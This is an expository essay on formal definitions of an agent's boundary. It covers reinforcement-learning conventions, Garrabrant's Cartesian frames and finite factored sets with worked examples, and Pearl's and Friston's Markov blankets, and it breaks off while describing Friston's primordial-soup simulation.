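# Formal definitions of agent boundaries and dynamic accounts of agency

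## What must a definition of an agent's boundary do?

Researchers in artificial intelligence, biology and philosophy use the word *agent* for a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and pursues goals. The usual examples are people, animals and robots, though some researchers also count companies and nation states, which is disputed. A mathematical model of an agent has to specify which part of the world is the agent and which is its environment. The agent's boundary is whatever separates the two under a given formal definition.

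Several theories define an agent's boundary formally. Cartesian frames and finite factored sets, both from mathematical work on agency, divide up the possible states of the world. Markov blankets, from statistics, are layers of variables that make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. Other measures count the bits of information that leak across the boundary. Critics object that these tools describe a fixed boundary, whereas animals move, cells replace their material and people pick up tools. Supporters of some frameworks claim to account for boundaries that change. These frameworks include active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two sides of one process.

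### The ordinary picture

Textbooks give the boundary between agent and environment as part of the problem. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (the study of how a system learns from rewards), the only signals that cross this boundary are states, actions and rewards. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and a new state.

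Sutton and Barto draw the agent's boundary at the limit of its control, so anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. *Agents and Environments*, a section of an online textbook of artificial intelligence, instead counts the body as part of the agent, along with a controller that steers it. Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary depends on the modeller's purpose. In one exercise, they describe how a driver's actions could be defined as turns of the steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. They ask the student whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these definitions, or whether the choice is free.

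Where a modeller draws the boundary can change theoretical results even when it does not change the agent's behaviour. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a program that learns a video game from screen images that have first been shrunk. A modeller can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. The program does the same thing either way, but its "optimal value function", which gives the best total reward obtainable from each state, changes because the states have changed. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner cannot distinguish between two equally likely situations, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and it predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that makes them indistinguishable is counted as part of the environment, there is one state, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average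 reward of 0.5. If that step is counted as part of the agent, there are two states, the prediction is wrong in each, and the same theorem guarantees only −0.5. The learner has only one available action, so its behaviour cannot explain the difference. Jiang proposes an analysis whose assumptions and guarantees stay the same wherever the boundary is drawn.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries. They treat having a boundary as one of four conditions of agency, along with being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to inputs in pursuit of that goal. In an example they borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person uses a stick to act and to feel the way, and an observer can reasonably count the stick as part of the agent or not. Their argument makes it hard to believe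 that each agent has one true boundary, but some boundaries may still be better than others, and they leave open which principles should decide between them.

### What physics leaves out

Physics does not settle where an agent's boundary lies. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is not part of the game. Emmy lives in the real world. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, is smaller than the world she has to understand, and has no well-defined input and output channels. If the world contains a second copy of Emmy that runs the same reasoning, it is unclear whether her decision controls one body or two.

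The textbook picture also leaves out influences that bypass the senses. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives two examples: a mushroom that changes how the eater thinks, and an anvil that lands on the agent's head and destroys it.

Biehl (2017) points out in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that if the laws of physics are the same everywhere, they are the same in a volume of space that contains a human and in one that does not. Yet the two volumes differ. For example, Biehl notes that the one without humans is usually far less dangerous. A definition of an agent's boundary has to capture this difference even though the basic laws of physics do not refer to agents.

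### A thermostat, a room and the weather

Most attempts to define an agent's boundary formally use the language of probability and causal graphs. A *random variable* is a quantity that can take several values, each with some probability. For example, let $W$ be the weather (cold or mild), $R$ the temperature of a room (chilly or warm) and $H$ the state of a heater that a thermostat switches on or off. The *joint distribution* of the three variables gives a probability for each of the eight combinations of values.

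A *causal graph* has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the weather affects the room and the room affects the thermostat, so the graph is $W \rightarrow R \rightarrow H$. A joint distribution fits such a graph if it meets the Markov condition, which means that it equals the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes:

$$p(w,r,h) = p(w)\,p(r \mid w)\,p(h \mid r).$$

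Suppose that cold and mild days are equally common, that the room is chilly on 75% of cold days and 25% of mild ones, and that the thermostat sets the heater correctly 90% of the time. The heater then runs on 70% of cold days and 30% of mild ones. Someone who sees only the heater gets about 0.12 bits of information about the weather, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

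Now let the observer read the room thermometer first. In a chilly room the heater runs nine times in ten, whatever the weather, so the heater gives no further clue. Weather and heater are *conditionally independent* given the room temperature: once a third variable is known, learning one of the two tells nothing more about the other. In symbols, $p(w,h \mid r) = p(w \mid r)\,p(h \mid r)$. Any departure from this equality has a size, the *conditional mutual information*:

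$$I(W;H \mid R) = \sum_{w,r,h} p(w,r,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w,h \mid r)}{p(w \mid r)\,p(h \mid r)}.$$

Conditional mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable gives about another to someone who already knows the third. It is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent, as they are here. If the thermostat also has an outdoor sensor, so that the heater always runs when the room and the weather are both cold, never runs when both are warm, and runs half the time when only one is cold, the conditional mutual information rises to about 0.29 bits. The room temperature then no longer separates the thermostat from the weather.

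So far the example has no time in it, and the heater never warms the room. We can change this by giving each variable a value at every moment and letting the heater's state affect the room temperature at the next moment. The result is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Its transition matrix, a table of 64 numbers, gives the probability of passing from each of the eight combinations of values to each of the eight. Biehl uses Markov chains as miniature universes because they include systems such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that all switch on and off by the same rule. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, point out that the transition matrix fixes the entire dynamics, which seems to leave nothing for an agent inside the chain to do. The matrix also does not mark the heater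 as being on the agent's side of the boundary.

Feedback can also undo the separation between heater and weather. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller similar to a thermostat. The controller raises or lowers its output $O$ at a rate proportional to the gap between the target and the sensed value $P$, while a disturbance $D$, such as the weather, also affects that value, so that $P = O + D$. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, to which it has no direct causal link, and 0.002 with the sensed value, to which it is directly linked. A good controller cancels almost all of the disturbance's effect on the quantity it controls.

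An observer looking for a boundary in these correlations would group the heater with the weather and leave out the temperature that connects them. Conditioning on the temperature does not help. Since $P = O + D$, anyone who knows the sensed value and the disturbance at a given moment can calculate the output exactly, even though the disturbance reaches the controller only through the sensed value. Kennaway stresses that more data or slightly different settings would not remove the effect, because it follows from what controllers do. A boundary based on causal arrows can therefore differ from one based on statistical dependence, so a definition must specify which it uses.

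### Objects and features

Definitions also differ in what they divide. One approach starts from a list of objects, such as atoms or the cells of a grid, and sorts them into those inside the agent and those outside. The other starts from the *state space*, the set of all possible states of the world, and divides it into features that can vary freely of one another, one for the agent and one for the environment. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant sets the two side by side. With $r$ for the collection of objects and $S$ for the state space, they come to

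$$r = a \sqcup e \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = A \times E.$$

On the left, every object falls into exactly one of two groups. On the right, every state of the world is a pair consisting of one state of the agent and one state of the environment.

Every sorting of objects yields a division of the state space, with the joint state of the inside objects as one feature and the joint state of the outside objects as the other. The reverse is not true. The room and its heater, for example, have four possible joint states. One feature of those states is whether the room is chilly. Another is whether the heater matches the room, running if the room is chilly and idle if it is warm. The two features can vary independently, and together they determine the state. But the second feature depends on both the room and the heater, so no sorting of objects corresponds to this division.

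Garrabrant prefers features because the world doesn't come already divided into the right objects. A gene, a meme or an algorithm can occur in many physical places, so a list of atoms identifies it poorly. But using features also allows many more possible divisions, most of which have nothing to do with agents.

Under either approach, a boundary can be thin, with everything either inside or outside, or thick, with a layer that the inside and outside share. The room temperature in the first thermostat example is a thick boundary in terms of features. Garrabrant at first used "boundary" only for sorting objects. Andrew Critch, whose series of essays on boundaries had prompted the post, replied that the word should cover both approaches, and Garrabrant agreed.

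### Three senses of "static"

Garrabrant deliberately leaves open whether an object is a cell that lasts through time or a cell at one moment. The choice matters a great deal because the objection that a definition is static can mean three different things, and a definition that avoids one version of the objection may still be open to another.

Some definitions are *timeless*, meaning that they do not represent time. In the first thermostat model, for example, the weather affects the room, the room affects the heater, and nothing happens next. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2023) trace the intuition behind Markov blankets to such networks, which have neither loops nor time. Living systems have many loops and stay away from equilibrium. Aguilera and Buckley argue that the resulting couplings make Markov blankets highly unusual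 and confine them to particular cases.

A definition can include time and still use a *fixed assignment*, in which the same variables make up the inside, the boundary and the outside at every moment. This is a sensible assumption for a thermostat on a wall, but it fails within seconds for a dog crossing a field if the model's variables describe patches of ground. A commenter on Demski's post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* describes most examples of Markov blankets in the literature as static in this sense, but adds that the concept does not require it. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, likewise argues that the statistical boundary of a living agent is neither unique nor stationary.

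A definition that can track a moving agent, such as a dog crossing a field, may still take the agent's boundary as given and not explain what maintains it. A thermostat's casing lasts whether or not the power is on. In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, Nave (2022) argues that living things are different because they continually destroy and regenerate their own boundaries. She concludes that stable Markov blankets are not found in organisms or in any model that captures the conditions under which organisms exist. This conclusion is more contestable than the biology, since it depends on whether a stable blanket must keep the same material or only the same arrangement.

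Biehl proposes that a definition fails if it rules out something that some agents do, though it need not require every bounded system to do it. By this standard, a definition has to allow for agents that consist of several parts, that exchange those parts while remaining the same agent, and that would have been somewhere else, or not existed, if history had gone differently. A definition can also be too broad. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries but which few people would call an agent.

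Five cases test a definition of an agent's boundary. A walking animal's boundary changes place. A flame persists while gas streams through it, and a cell replaces its matter, including its membrane. A rock has a boundary but apparently no agency. A person who mounts a bicycle gains new things to sense and control.

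## How do Cartesian frames and finite factored sets divide an agent from its environment?

Cartesian frames and finite factored sets both divide the state space rather than a list of objects. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed the two theories in 2020 and 2021. A Cartesian frame is a table showing which world results from each of an agent's options in each possible environment. A finite factored set describes the state space through any number of independent features and derives a time order from them.

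### Options, environments and worlds

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines a Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds as a triple $C = (A, E, \cdot)$. The set $A$ contains the agent's options and the set $E$ contains the possible environments. The dot stands for a function that takes one option and one environment and gives the resulting world:

$$\cdot : A \times E \to W.$$

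A small Cartesian frame can be written as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each environment. Game theorists use similar tables, but theirs contain payoffs. A Cartesian frame describes only what the agent could do, without specifying its goals or predicting what it will choose.

In Garrabrant's main example, an agent either carries an umbrella ($u$) or does not ($n$), while the weather is either rainy ($r$) or sunny ($s$):

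$$C_1 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

Any set of worlds corresponds to a property. For example, $\{ur, us\}$ is the property that the agent has an umbrella. The agent can *ensure* a property if at least one row lies entirely inside the set, and can *prevent* it if at least one row lies entirely outside. If the agent can do both, it *controls* the property. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. By taking the umbrella, it can also ensure that it either has an umbrella or is in the rain, but it cannot prevent this, because leaving the umbrella at home does not stop the rain.

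Controllable properties correspond to outputs in the textbook picture, and observable properties correspond to inputs. An agent can *observe* a property if it can make its behaviour depend on that property. More exactly, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent must have an option that gives the same result as $a_0$ whenever the property holds and as $a_1$ whenever it does not. The agent in $C_1$ cannot observe rain, because no row of the table represents "take the umbrella only if it rains".

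To let the agent check the weather first, Garrabrant adds two rows:

$$C_2 = \begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \\ u \text{ only in rain} & ur & ns \\ u \text{ only in sun} & nr & us \end{array}$$

This agent can observe rain. It also controls a new property, $\{ur, ns\}$, which is that the umbrella matches the weather. The table would look the same whether the agent's basic options were carrying and not carrying the umbrella or matching and mismatching the weather. The first reading is natural, with the other two options as policies built from the basic ones, but *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* deliberately favours neither. The theory can therefore be used without settling whether a speaker's output is a movement of the mouth or a word.

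No agent can both observe and control the same property. Suppose that in some environment, option $a_0$ leads to a world with the property and option $a_1$ leads to a world without it. If the agent could observe the property, it would also have an option that copies $a_1$ when the property holds and $a_0$ when it does not. That option is contradictory in this environment, because if the resulting world had the property, the option would have copied $a_1$, which leads to a world without it, and if the world lacked the property, the option would have copied $a_0$, which leads to a world with it. The agent can therefore observe only properties that the environment alone determines. For example, an agent that can choose any world outright can observe nothing, whereas an agent with only one option can observe everything but change nothing.

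These definitions of control and observation sometimes depart from the words' ordinary meanings. Garrabrant adds a third environment to the umbrella example, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now includes the meteor world, so there is no property the agent can both ensure and prevent, and it controls nothing. Yet it counts as observing the meteor. All of its options have the same result if the meteor strikes, so it trivially has an option for every policy that depends on the meteor. Observation as defined here requires neither a sense organ nor an agent that exists at the time. The example does meet one of Biehl's demands, that a definition allow for agents that would not have existed if history had gone differently.

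A Cartesian frame does not show which of its two sides is an agent. Swapping the rows and columns gives another Cartesian frame, in which the weather is the agent, rain and sun are its options, and the umbrella carrier is part of its environment. Every theorem about agents has a corresponding theorem about environments. The theory can therefore describe boundaries that someone has already drawn, but it would not distinguish a person from a rock.

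### Comparing frames

Frames can describe a change in an agent's options if we compare the tables before and after the change. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a driver who chooses between a seaside road and a highway. She values the seaside road at 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway at 5 in all three. She then discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, which adds a row to her table.

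A *morphism* from one frame to another relates the two tables. It consists of a function $g$ that takes each option in the first frame to an option in the second, and a function $h$ that takes each environment in the second frame back to one in the first, such that the results agree:

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f,$$

where $\star$ is the second frame's function from options and environments to worlds. If a morphism exists, the agent in the second frame is at least as powerful as the agent in the first. There is a morphism from the driver's old table to her new one, because all her old options are still there. There is none in the other direction, because the old table does not contain a 6.

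Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild use related tools to model an agent with one frame before it makes a commitment and another after. They treat the committed agent, which has fewer options, as a subagent of the earlier one. However, neither frame includes the process by which the earlier agent becomes the committed one.

Time is also hard to find within a single frame, because each world is an entire history and each option covers everything the agent would do during it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* tries to recover time from the pattern of entries in the table. A year later, Garrabrant judged that Cartesian frames had mostly failed at this and that finite factored sets had succeeded.

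### Factors, histories and orthogonality

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) begins with a finite set $S$ of states and no variables. A *partition* of $S$ divides it into non-overlapping parts that together contain every state. Garrabrant suggests in an interview with Filan, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, thinking of a partition as a question, such as "what is the first bit?", with each part containing the states that share an answer. A *factorisation* of $S$ is a set $B$ of such questions, each with at least two possible answers, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one state. A finite factored set is the pair $F = (S, B)$, and the questions in $B$ are its *factors*.

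For example, take the four strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let $X$ be the first bit, $Y$ the second bit, and $V$ their XOR, which is whether the two bits differ. Any two of these identify the string, so each of the three pairs is a factorisation. A fourth factorisation has a single factor, the question "which string is it?". The number of factorisations rises quickly with the number of states. The eight states of the thermostat model, with its weather, room and heater, have 1,681, and a set of twelve states has more than 13 million.

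Once we have chosen the factors, every other variable depends on some of them. The *history* of a variable $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors whose values determine it. Garrabrant defines two relations from histories:

$$X \perp Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing, \qquad X \le Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y).$$

On the left, $X$ and $Y$ are *orthogonal* if they depend on no common factor. On the right, $X$ is *before* $Y$ if $Y$ depends on every factor that $X$ depends on, and strictly before $Y$ if $Y$ also depends on another factor. For instance, if the factors are the first bit and the XOR, both are strictly before the second bit.

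*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) explains this order, which does not involve a clock, by imagining that someone learns the values of the factors one at a time. If $X$ is before $Y$, they will know $X$ no later than $Y$, whatever order they learn the factors in.

Conditional orthogonality is harder to define because new information can make independent factors dependent. Suppose the factors are two independent coins, and we learn that they landed the same way up. The first coin now reveals the second, so the history of the first coin given this information includes both. In general, the history of $X$ given an event $z$ is the smallest set of factors such that, within $z$, their values determine $X$ and do not restrict the values of the other factors. $X$ and $Y$ are orthogonal given $Z$ if, for every value $z$ of $Z$, their histories given $z$ have no factor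 in common.

### Why orthogonality matches independence

Nothing in these definitions refers to probability. The connection comes from what Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. A probability distribution on a factored set is one in which the factors are independent, so that the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its factors' values. According to the theorem, $X \perp Y \mid Z$ holds if and only if every such distribution $P$ satisfies

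$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

for all values $x$, $y$ and $z$. If $P(z)$ is not zero, this equation is the same as conditional independence.

The easier direction of the proof assumes that $X$ and $Y$ have separate histories given $z$. The factors then fall into two groups that $z$ constrains separately, with $X$ depending only on the first group and $Y$ only on the second. The probability of $z$ is therefore a product $pq$, with one term per group. Also requiring $x$ changes only $p$, say to $p'$, and requiring $y$ changes only $q$, say to $q'$. Both sides of the equation equal $p'q \cdot pq'$.

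For the other direction, Garrabrant represents events as polynomials. With two coins, let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the unknown probabilities of tails and heads for the first coin, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ those for the second. The event that the first coin lands heads has the polynomial $p_1 q_0 + p_1 q_1$, which factors into $p_1(q_0 + q_1)$, so conditioning on this event leaves the coins independent. The event that the coins match has the polynomial $p_0 q_0 + p_1 q_1$, which cannot be factored, so conditioning on it can make the coins dependent.

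If the independence equation holds for every distribution, its two sides must be the same polynomial. Polynomials, like whole numbers, break up into irreducible pieces in only one way, and the polynomial for $z$ has one piece for each cluster of factors that $z$ ties together. If $X$ and $Y$ both depended on the same cluster, the piece for that cluster would have to divide the polynomial for $x \cap z$ for every $x$, or the polynomial for $y \cap z$ for every $y$. In the first case, learning $x$ would not restrict the cluster, so $X$ would not depend on it. In the second case, the same would be true of $Y$. Both cases contradict the assumption that $X$ and $Y$ depend on the cluster.

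### Inferring time from two bits

The theorem makes it possible to infer an order in time from probabilities alone. Suppose the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities of 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. The first bit is 0 with probability 10%, and the two bits match (their XOR is 0) with probability 10%. Both are true only for 00, which has probability 1%, or 10% of 10%. The probabilities of the other three combinations also multiply this way, so the first bit is independent of the XOR. It is not independent of the second bit, which is 0 with probability 82%. If the two bits were independent, 00 would have a probability of 8.2% rather than 1%.

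If the independence between the first bit $X$ and the XOR $V$ reflects orthogonality, then $X$ comes before the second bit $Y$. The values of $Y$ and $V$ determine $X$, so every factor in the history of $X$ must be in the history of $Y$ or of $V$. None can be in the history of $V$, because $X$ and $V$ are orthogonal, so the whole history of $X$ lies within the history of $Y$. By the same argument, so does the history of $V$, which is not empty and shares no factors with the history of $X$. The second bit therefore depends on every factor that the first bit depends on, and on at least one other.

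This would fit a process that first picks a bit and then writes down its opposite nine times out of ten. A causal graph with only the two bits as nodes could not reveal this order, because an arrow in either direction fits any joint distribution of two variables. Garrabrant can infer more because he considers every question one could ask about the strings, not just the two bits.

The order that Garrabrant infers differs slightly from the everyday one, because the XOR also comes before the second bit, even though an observer would have to see both bits to know whether they match. He suggests that "before" partly captures which concepts are more basic. His example is a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. Instead of using colour, one could describe the symbol by its number and by whether it belongs to an artificial category containing blue 0s and green 1s.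 The theory gives a reason to prefer colour, since the artificial category depends on both colour and number.

The inference fails if the independence is a coincidence. Let $X$ be whether a person is taller than the median and $Y$ whether they are older than the median. Each has probability one half, so each is independent of whether the two match, however closely height and age are related. By this inference, height would come strictly before age and age strictly before height. Both cannot hold in a factored set, so at least one of the independences does not come from orthogonality. Similarly, the first of two fair coins is independent of their XOR, but this independence would disappear if the second coin landed heads 51% of the time. Garrabrant acknowledges that his theory has no reasonable way to handle four equally likely states.

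### The agent as a factor

Garrabrant applies factored sets to agents using *models*. A model of a set of worlds is a factored set together with a function from its states to the worlds. A model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it does not record which factor is the agent.

The agent that checks the weather before taking an umbrella can be a single factor with four options. Splitting it into two factors, one for what it would do in rain and one for what it would do in sun, is more revealing. With the weather, that makes three factors and eight states. These correspond to only four worlds, because the plan for rain makes no difference on a sunny day. Both plans are orthogonal to the weather. But whether the agent carries an umbrella depends on all three factors, so it is not orthogonal to the weather. Similarly, any agent that responds to its surroundings can have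 a policy that is independent of the environment, even though its behaviour is not. A factor representing an agent therefore usually represents its policy, not its body or movements.

Garrabrant also uses factored sets to define when an agent observes an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens. If the event does not happen, the choice must also be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The plan for rain meets both conditions when the event is rain. But if a reliable predictor fills a transparent box according to what a person would choose, and that person then looks inside, Garrabrant denies that the person observes the contents in his sense, because the contents depend on the choice.

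### Thin and thick boundaries

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant uses orthogonality to describe boundaries. If the boundary is thin, so that $S = A \times E$, any state of the agent can occur with any state of the environment. At most real boundaries, some combinations are impossible, because the agent and its environment meet somewhere and their states must be consistent there.

Garrabrant illustrates thick boundaries with continuous functions, which we can picture as temperature maps. Suppose that the state of the world is a map of the temperature at every point of a landscape, and that temperature never jumps from one point to the next. Let the agent be a region of this landscape, including its edge, and let the environment be everything else, also including the edge. Not every map of the inside fits every map of the outside, because the two must show the same temperatures along the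 edge. But once we fix the temperatures $b$ along the edge, any inside map that agrees with them fits any outside map that does. If $B$ is the set of possible states of the edge, and $A_b$ and $E_b$ are the inside and outside maps that agree with $b$, then

$$S = \bigsqcup_{b \in B} A_b \times E_b.$$

The state space is now a collection of products, one for each state of the boundary, rather than a single product. The boundary *screens off* the inside from the outside, meaning the two are orthogonal given the boundary. A thin boundary is the special case in which $B$ has only one member. Garrabrant stresses that "independent" here refers to which combinations are possible, not how probable they are.

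He interprets this independence as two kinds of protection. A boundary gives the agent privacy if it keeps information about the inside from getting out, and it preserves the agent's free will if it stops features of the outside from controlling the inside.

Garrabrant suggests that, under this approach, an agent's boundary may include the history of its development. If an animal's habits and its present surroundings both reflect the valley where it grew up, they share factors, and the current state of its skin does not screen them off from each other. A boundary that does screen them off has to include facts about the valley's past. Such a boundary meets the formal definition, but a biologist would not look for it around an animal.

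Garrabrant accepts this partly because of his view of time. He writes that since 2016 he has avoided models in which agents exist within a pre-existing linear time, and he regards orthogonality and time as basically the same concept. The definitions partly support this view. Orthogonality means that two histories are disjoint, while "before" means that one history contains the other. He proves that $X$ is before $Y$ exactly when every variable orthogonal to $Y$ is orthogonal to $X$, so orthogonality determines the order in time. But this does not show that ordinary clock time is unnecessary for describing a living boundary. Garrabrant concedes that his view is not very workable as advice, and that anyone who can say something interesting about boundaries with a simpler notion of time should do so.

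### Can the inside and the outside trade places?

A factored set has a fixed list of factors, which suggests that it can describe only a fixed boundary. A small example shows that this is too quick. Suppose that a world has two patches of ground, $X$ and $Y$, each either warm (1) or cold (0), and that an agent occupies one of them. A third factor, $M$, is 0 if the agent is on patch $X$ and 1 if it is on patch $Y$. The agent's variable $A$ is the state of the patch that it occupies, and the environment's variable $E$ is the state of the other patch:

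$$A = \begin{cases} X & \text{if } M = 0 \\ Y & \text{if } M = 1 \end{cases} \qquad E = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } M = 0 \\ X & \text{if } M = 1 \end{cases}$$

Both $A$ and $E$ depend on all three factors, so they are not orthogonal. For example, suppose the agent is equally likely to occupy either patch, and $X$ is warm with probability 0.9 and $Y$ with probability 0.1. Then $A$ and $E$ are each 1 half the time. If they were independent, both would be 1 with probability 0.25, but both are 1 only when both patches are warm, which happens with probability 0.09. Their covariance, a measure of how far two variables rise and fall together, is $0.09 - 0.25 = -0.16$. It is negative because an agent on warm ground is probably on patch $X$, so the other patch is probably cold.

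Suppose an observer knows $M$. If $M$ is 0, the agent's variable depends only on $X$ and the environment's only on $Y$. If $M$ is 1, $X$ and $Y$ swap roles. In both cases the histories are disjoint, so $A$ and $E$ are orthogonal given $M$, and $M$ is a thick boundary between them. The same patch of ground is inside the boundary in some states and outside it in others, so finite factored sets do not require an object to stay on one side.

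But this flexibility requires the boundary to include the agent's location. For an animal on a long walk, it would have to include the whole route, which matters for the argument from moving agents. The example also depends on $M$ being a factor in its own right. If the agent's location instead depends on the two patches, so that $M$ is 0 when they have the same temperature and 1 when they differ, then $M$ and $A$ together determine $E$, and the boundary no longer screens off the inside from the outside. This problem is realistic, because animals usually move in response to both their own state and their surroundings.

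It also becomes less clear what it means to change only the agent. If an agent on warm ground had been on cold ground, its patch might have been colder, or it might have been on the other patch. Garrabrant calls a variable *counterfactable* if its value fixes the values of all the factors in its history, so there is only one way to change it to a given value. The factors $M$, $X$ and $Y$ are counterfactable, but $A$ is not.

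Factored sets also come with an order of before and after, but they are static in another respect. Although Garrabrant mentions that boundaries are about maintaining orthogonality as well as having it, his definitions include no process that maintains it. A model in which a cell rebuilds its membrane could have the same histories and orthogonal variables as one in which the membrane simply persists.

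### Doubts and later work

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant himself describes the theory of finite factored sets as wrong in that it cannot represent the direction of entanglement. Orthogonality is symmetric, and if $X$ and $Y$ share a factor, they share it equally. So when a boundary fails, the theory cannot distinguish whether the outside is controlling the inside (a loss of free will) or merely learning about it (a loss of privacy). Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary, by contrast, treats inward and outward leaks separately.

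His other reservation is about the factors themselves. He writes that the project was largely about finding the one true underlying factorisation, and that he no longer expects things to be so simple. We may need several ways of dividing up the world at once, with no deeper set of factors that produces them all. One division might treat an organism as a physical body, and another might treat a gene or an algorithm as the agent. This doubt is more damaging than the first because a variable's history is defined only relative to a choice of factors. For example, the two bits are orthogonal if they are the factors, but not if the factors are the first bit and the XOR.

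*Factored Space Models* restates the theory, starting with a product of sets and treating every variable as a function on that product. Orthogonality becomes "structural independence" and the order of before and after becomes "structural time". The main result, like the fundamental theorem, is that variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent.

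The 2024 paper adds a precise comparison with causal graphs. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to turn any causal graph into a factored space, with one factor for each variable and each combination of values of its direct causes. The graph from weather to room temperature to heater needs five factors. One is the weather, two give the room temperature on a cold day and on a mild day, and two give the heater's state in a chilly room and in a warm one. The weather's history has one factor, the room temperature's has three and the heater's has all five, so structural time puts the variables in the same order as the arrows. Weather and heater are structurally independent given the room temperature, as the graph implies.

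Factored spaces can also represent cases that no causal graph captures. Consider three variables: the energies of all the particles in a gas, their average, and a noisy measurement of that average. The individual energies add no information about the measurement once we know the average, and the average adds none once we know the individual energies, because we can calculate it from them. Yet the measurement depends on both. No causal graph on these three variables implies exactly these facts. This matters for boundaries because an agent is related to its parts in the same way as the average is to the individual energies. A theory that covers both levels can treat a whole animal and its individual cells as variables in one model.

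Garrabrant's reservations still apply to the new version. Structural independence is still symmetrical, so it does not show which way information flows. The factored spaces are still finite, although Garrabrant had named continuous time as a major reason to extend the theory to infinitely many factors. The choice of factors also remains open. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every probability distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others. In the single-factor model, no two non-constant variables are orthogonal, so there is no thin boundary.

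## When does a Markov blanket separate a system from its surroundings?

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes the inside and the outside of a system conditionally independent. This independence has to hold only in the one probability distribution that describes the system, unlike the independence that follows from orthogonality in a finite factored set. The idea began as a tool for statistical calculation, and the neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it to define the boundaries of living things.

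### Pearl's definition

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for causal graphs without loops. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, use the knee-jerk reflex as an example:

$$\begin{array}{ccccccccc} I_d & \rightarrow & H & \rightarrow & S & \leftarrow & C & \leftarrow & I_p \\ & & & & \downarrow & & & & \\ & & & & M & \leftarrow & K & & \end{array}$$

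A doctor who intends to test a patient's knee reflex ($I_d$) strikes the knee with a hammer ($H$). Neurons in the spinal cord fire ($S$) and the leg moves ($M$). The patient may also intend to move the leg ($I_p$), in which case the brain sends a command ($C$) to the same neurons. Someone else might also kick the leg ($K$), which moves it without involving the neurons.

The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents (its direct causes), its children (its direct effects) and its children's other parents. The parents of $S$ are $H$ and $C$, its only child is $M$, and the other parent of $M$ is $K$. The blanket of $S$ is therefore $\{H, C, M, K\}$. Once these four variables are known, knowing the two intentions adds no information about whether the spinal neurons fired.

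The blanket includes $K$, even though $K$ neither affects the neurons nor responds to them, because knowing about a common effect makes its causes informative about each other. A blanket that includes the effect must therefore include the other causes too. Suppose that, given the hammer and the brain's command, the neurons have a 10% chance of firing. Someone else kicks the leg 10% of the time, and the leg moves if either event happens. If we see the leg move, the chance that the neurons fired rises to 53%. If we then learn that someone kicked the leg, the chance falls back to 10%.

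These four variables would still shield $S$ from the rest of the graph if $I_d$ were added to them, but not if any of the four were removed. Pearl called any shielding set a Markov blanket and the smallest one a Markov boundary. Many later authors use "Markov blanket" for the smallest set.

Statisticians use Markov blankets to reduce computation. Bruineberg and colleagues give an example with 18 hidden variables, in which a standard method estimates each variable by averaging over the other 17. For one of these variables, the method only needs to average over the six in its blanket. Every variable in a causal graph has a blanket, so having one does not show that a variable is an agent or has a physical boundary.

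### Friston's four kinds of variable

Friston applied Pearl's rule to a physical system in a 2013 paper, *Life as We Know It*. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe it, he simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that moved through a viscous fluid and affected one another only at short range. After the soup had apparently settled, he recorded which particles had electrochemical effects on which others. He labelled the eight most densely connected particles as internal. Their parents, children and children's other parents made up the blanket, which formed a layer around the internal particles, rather like a cell membrane.

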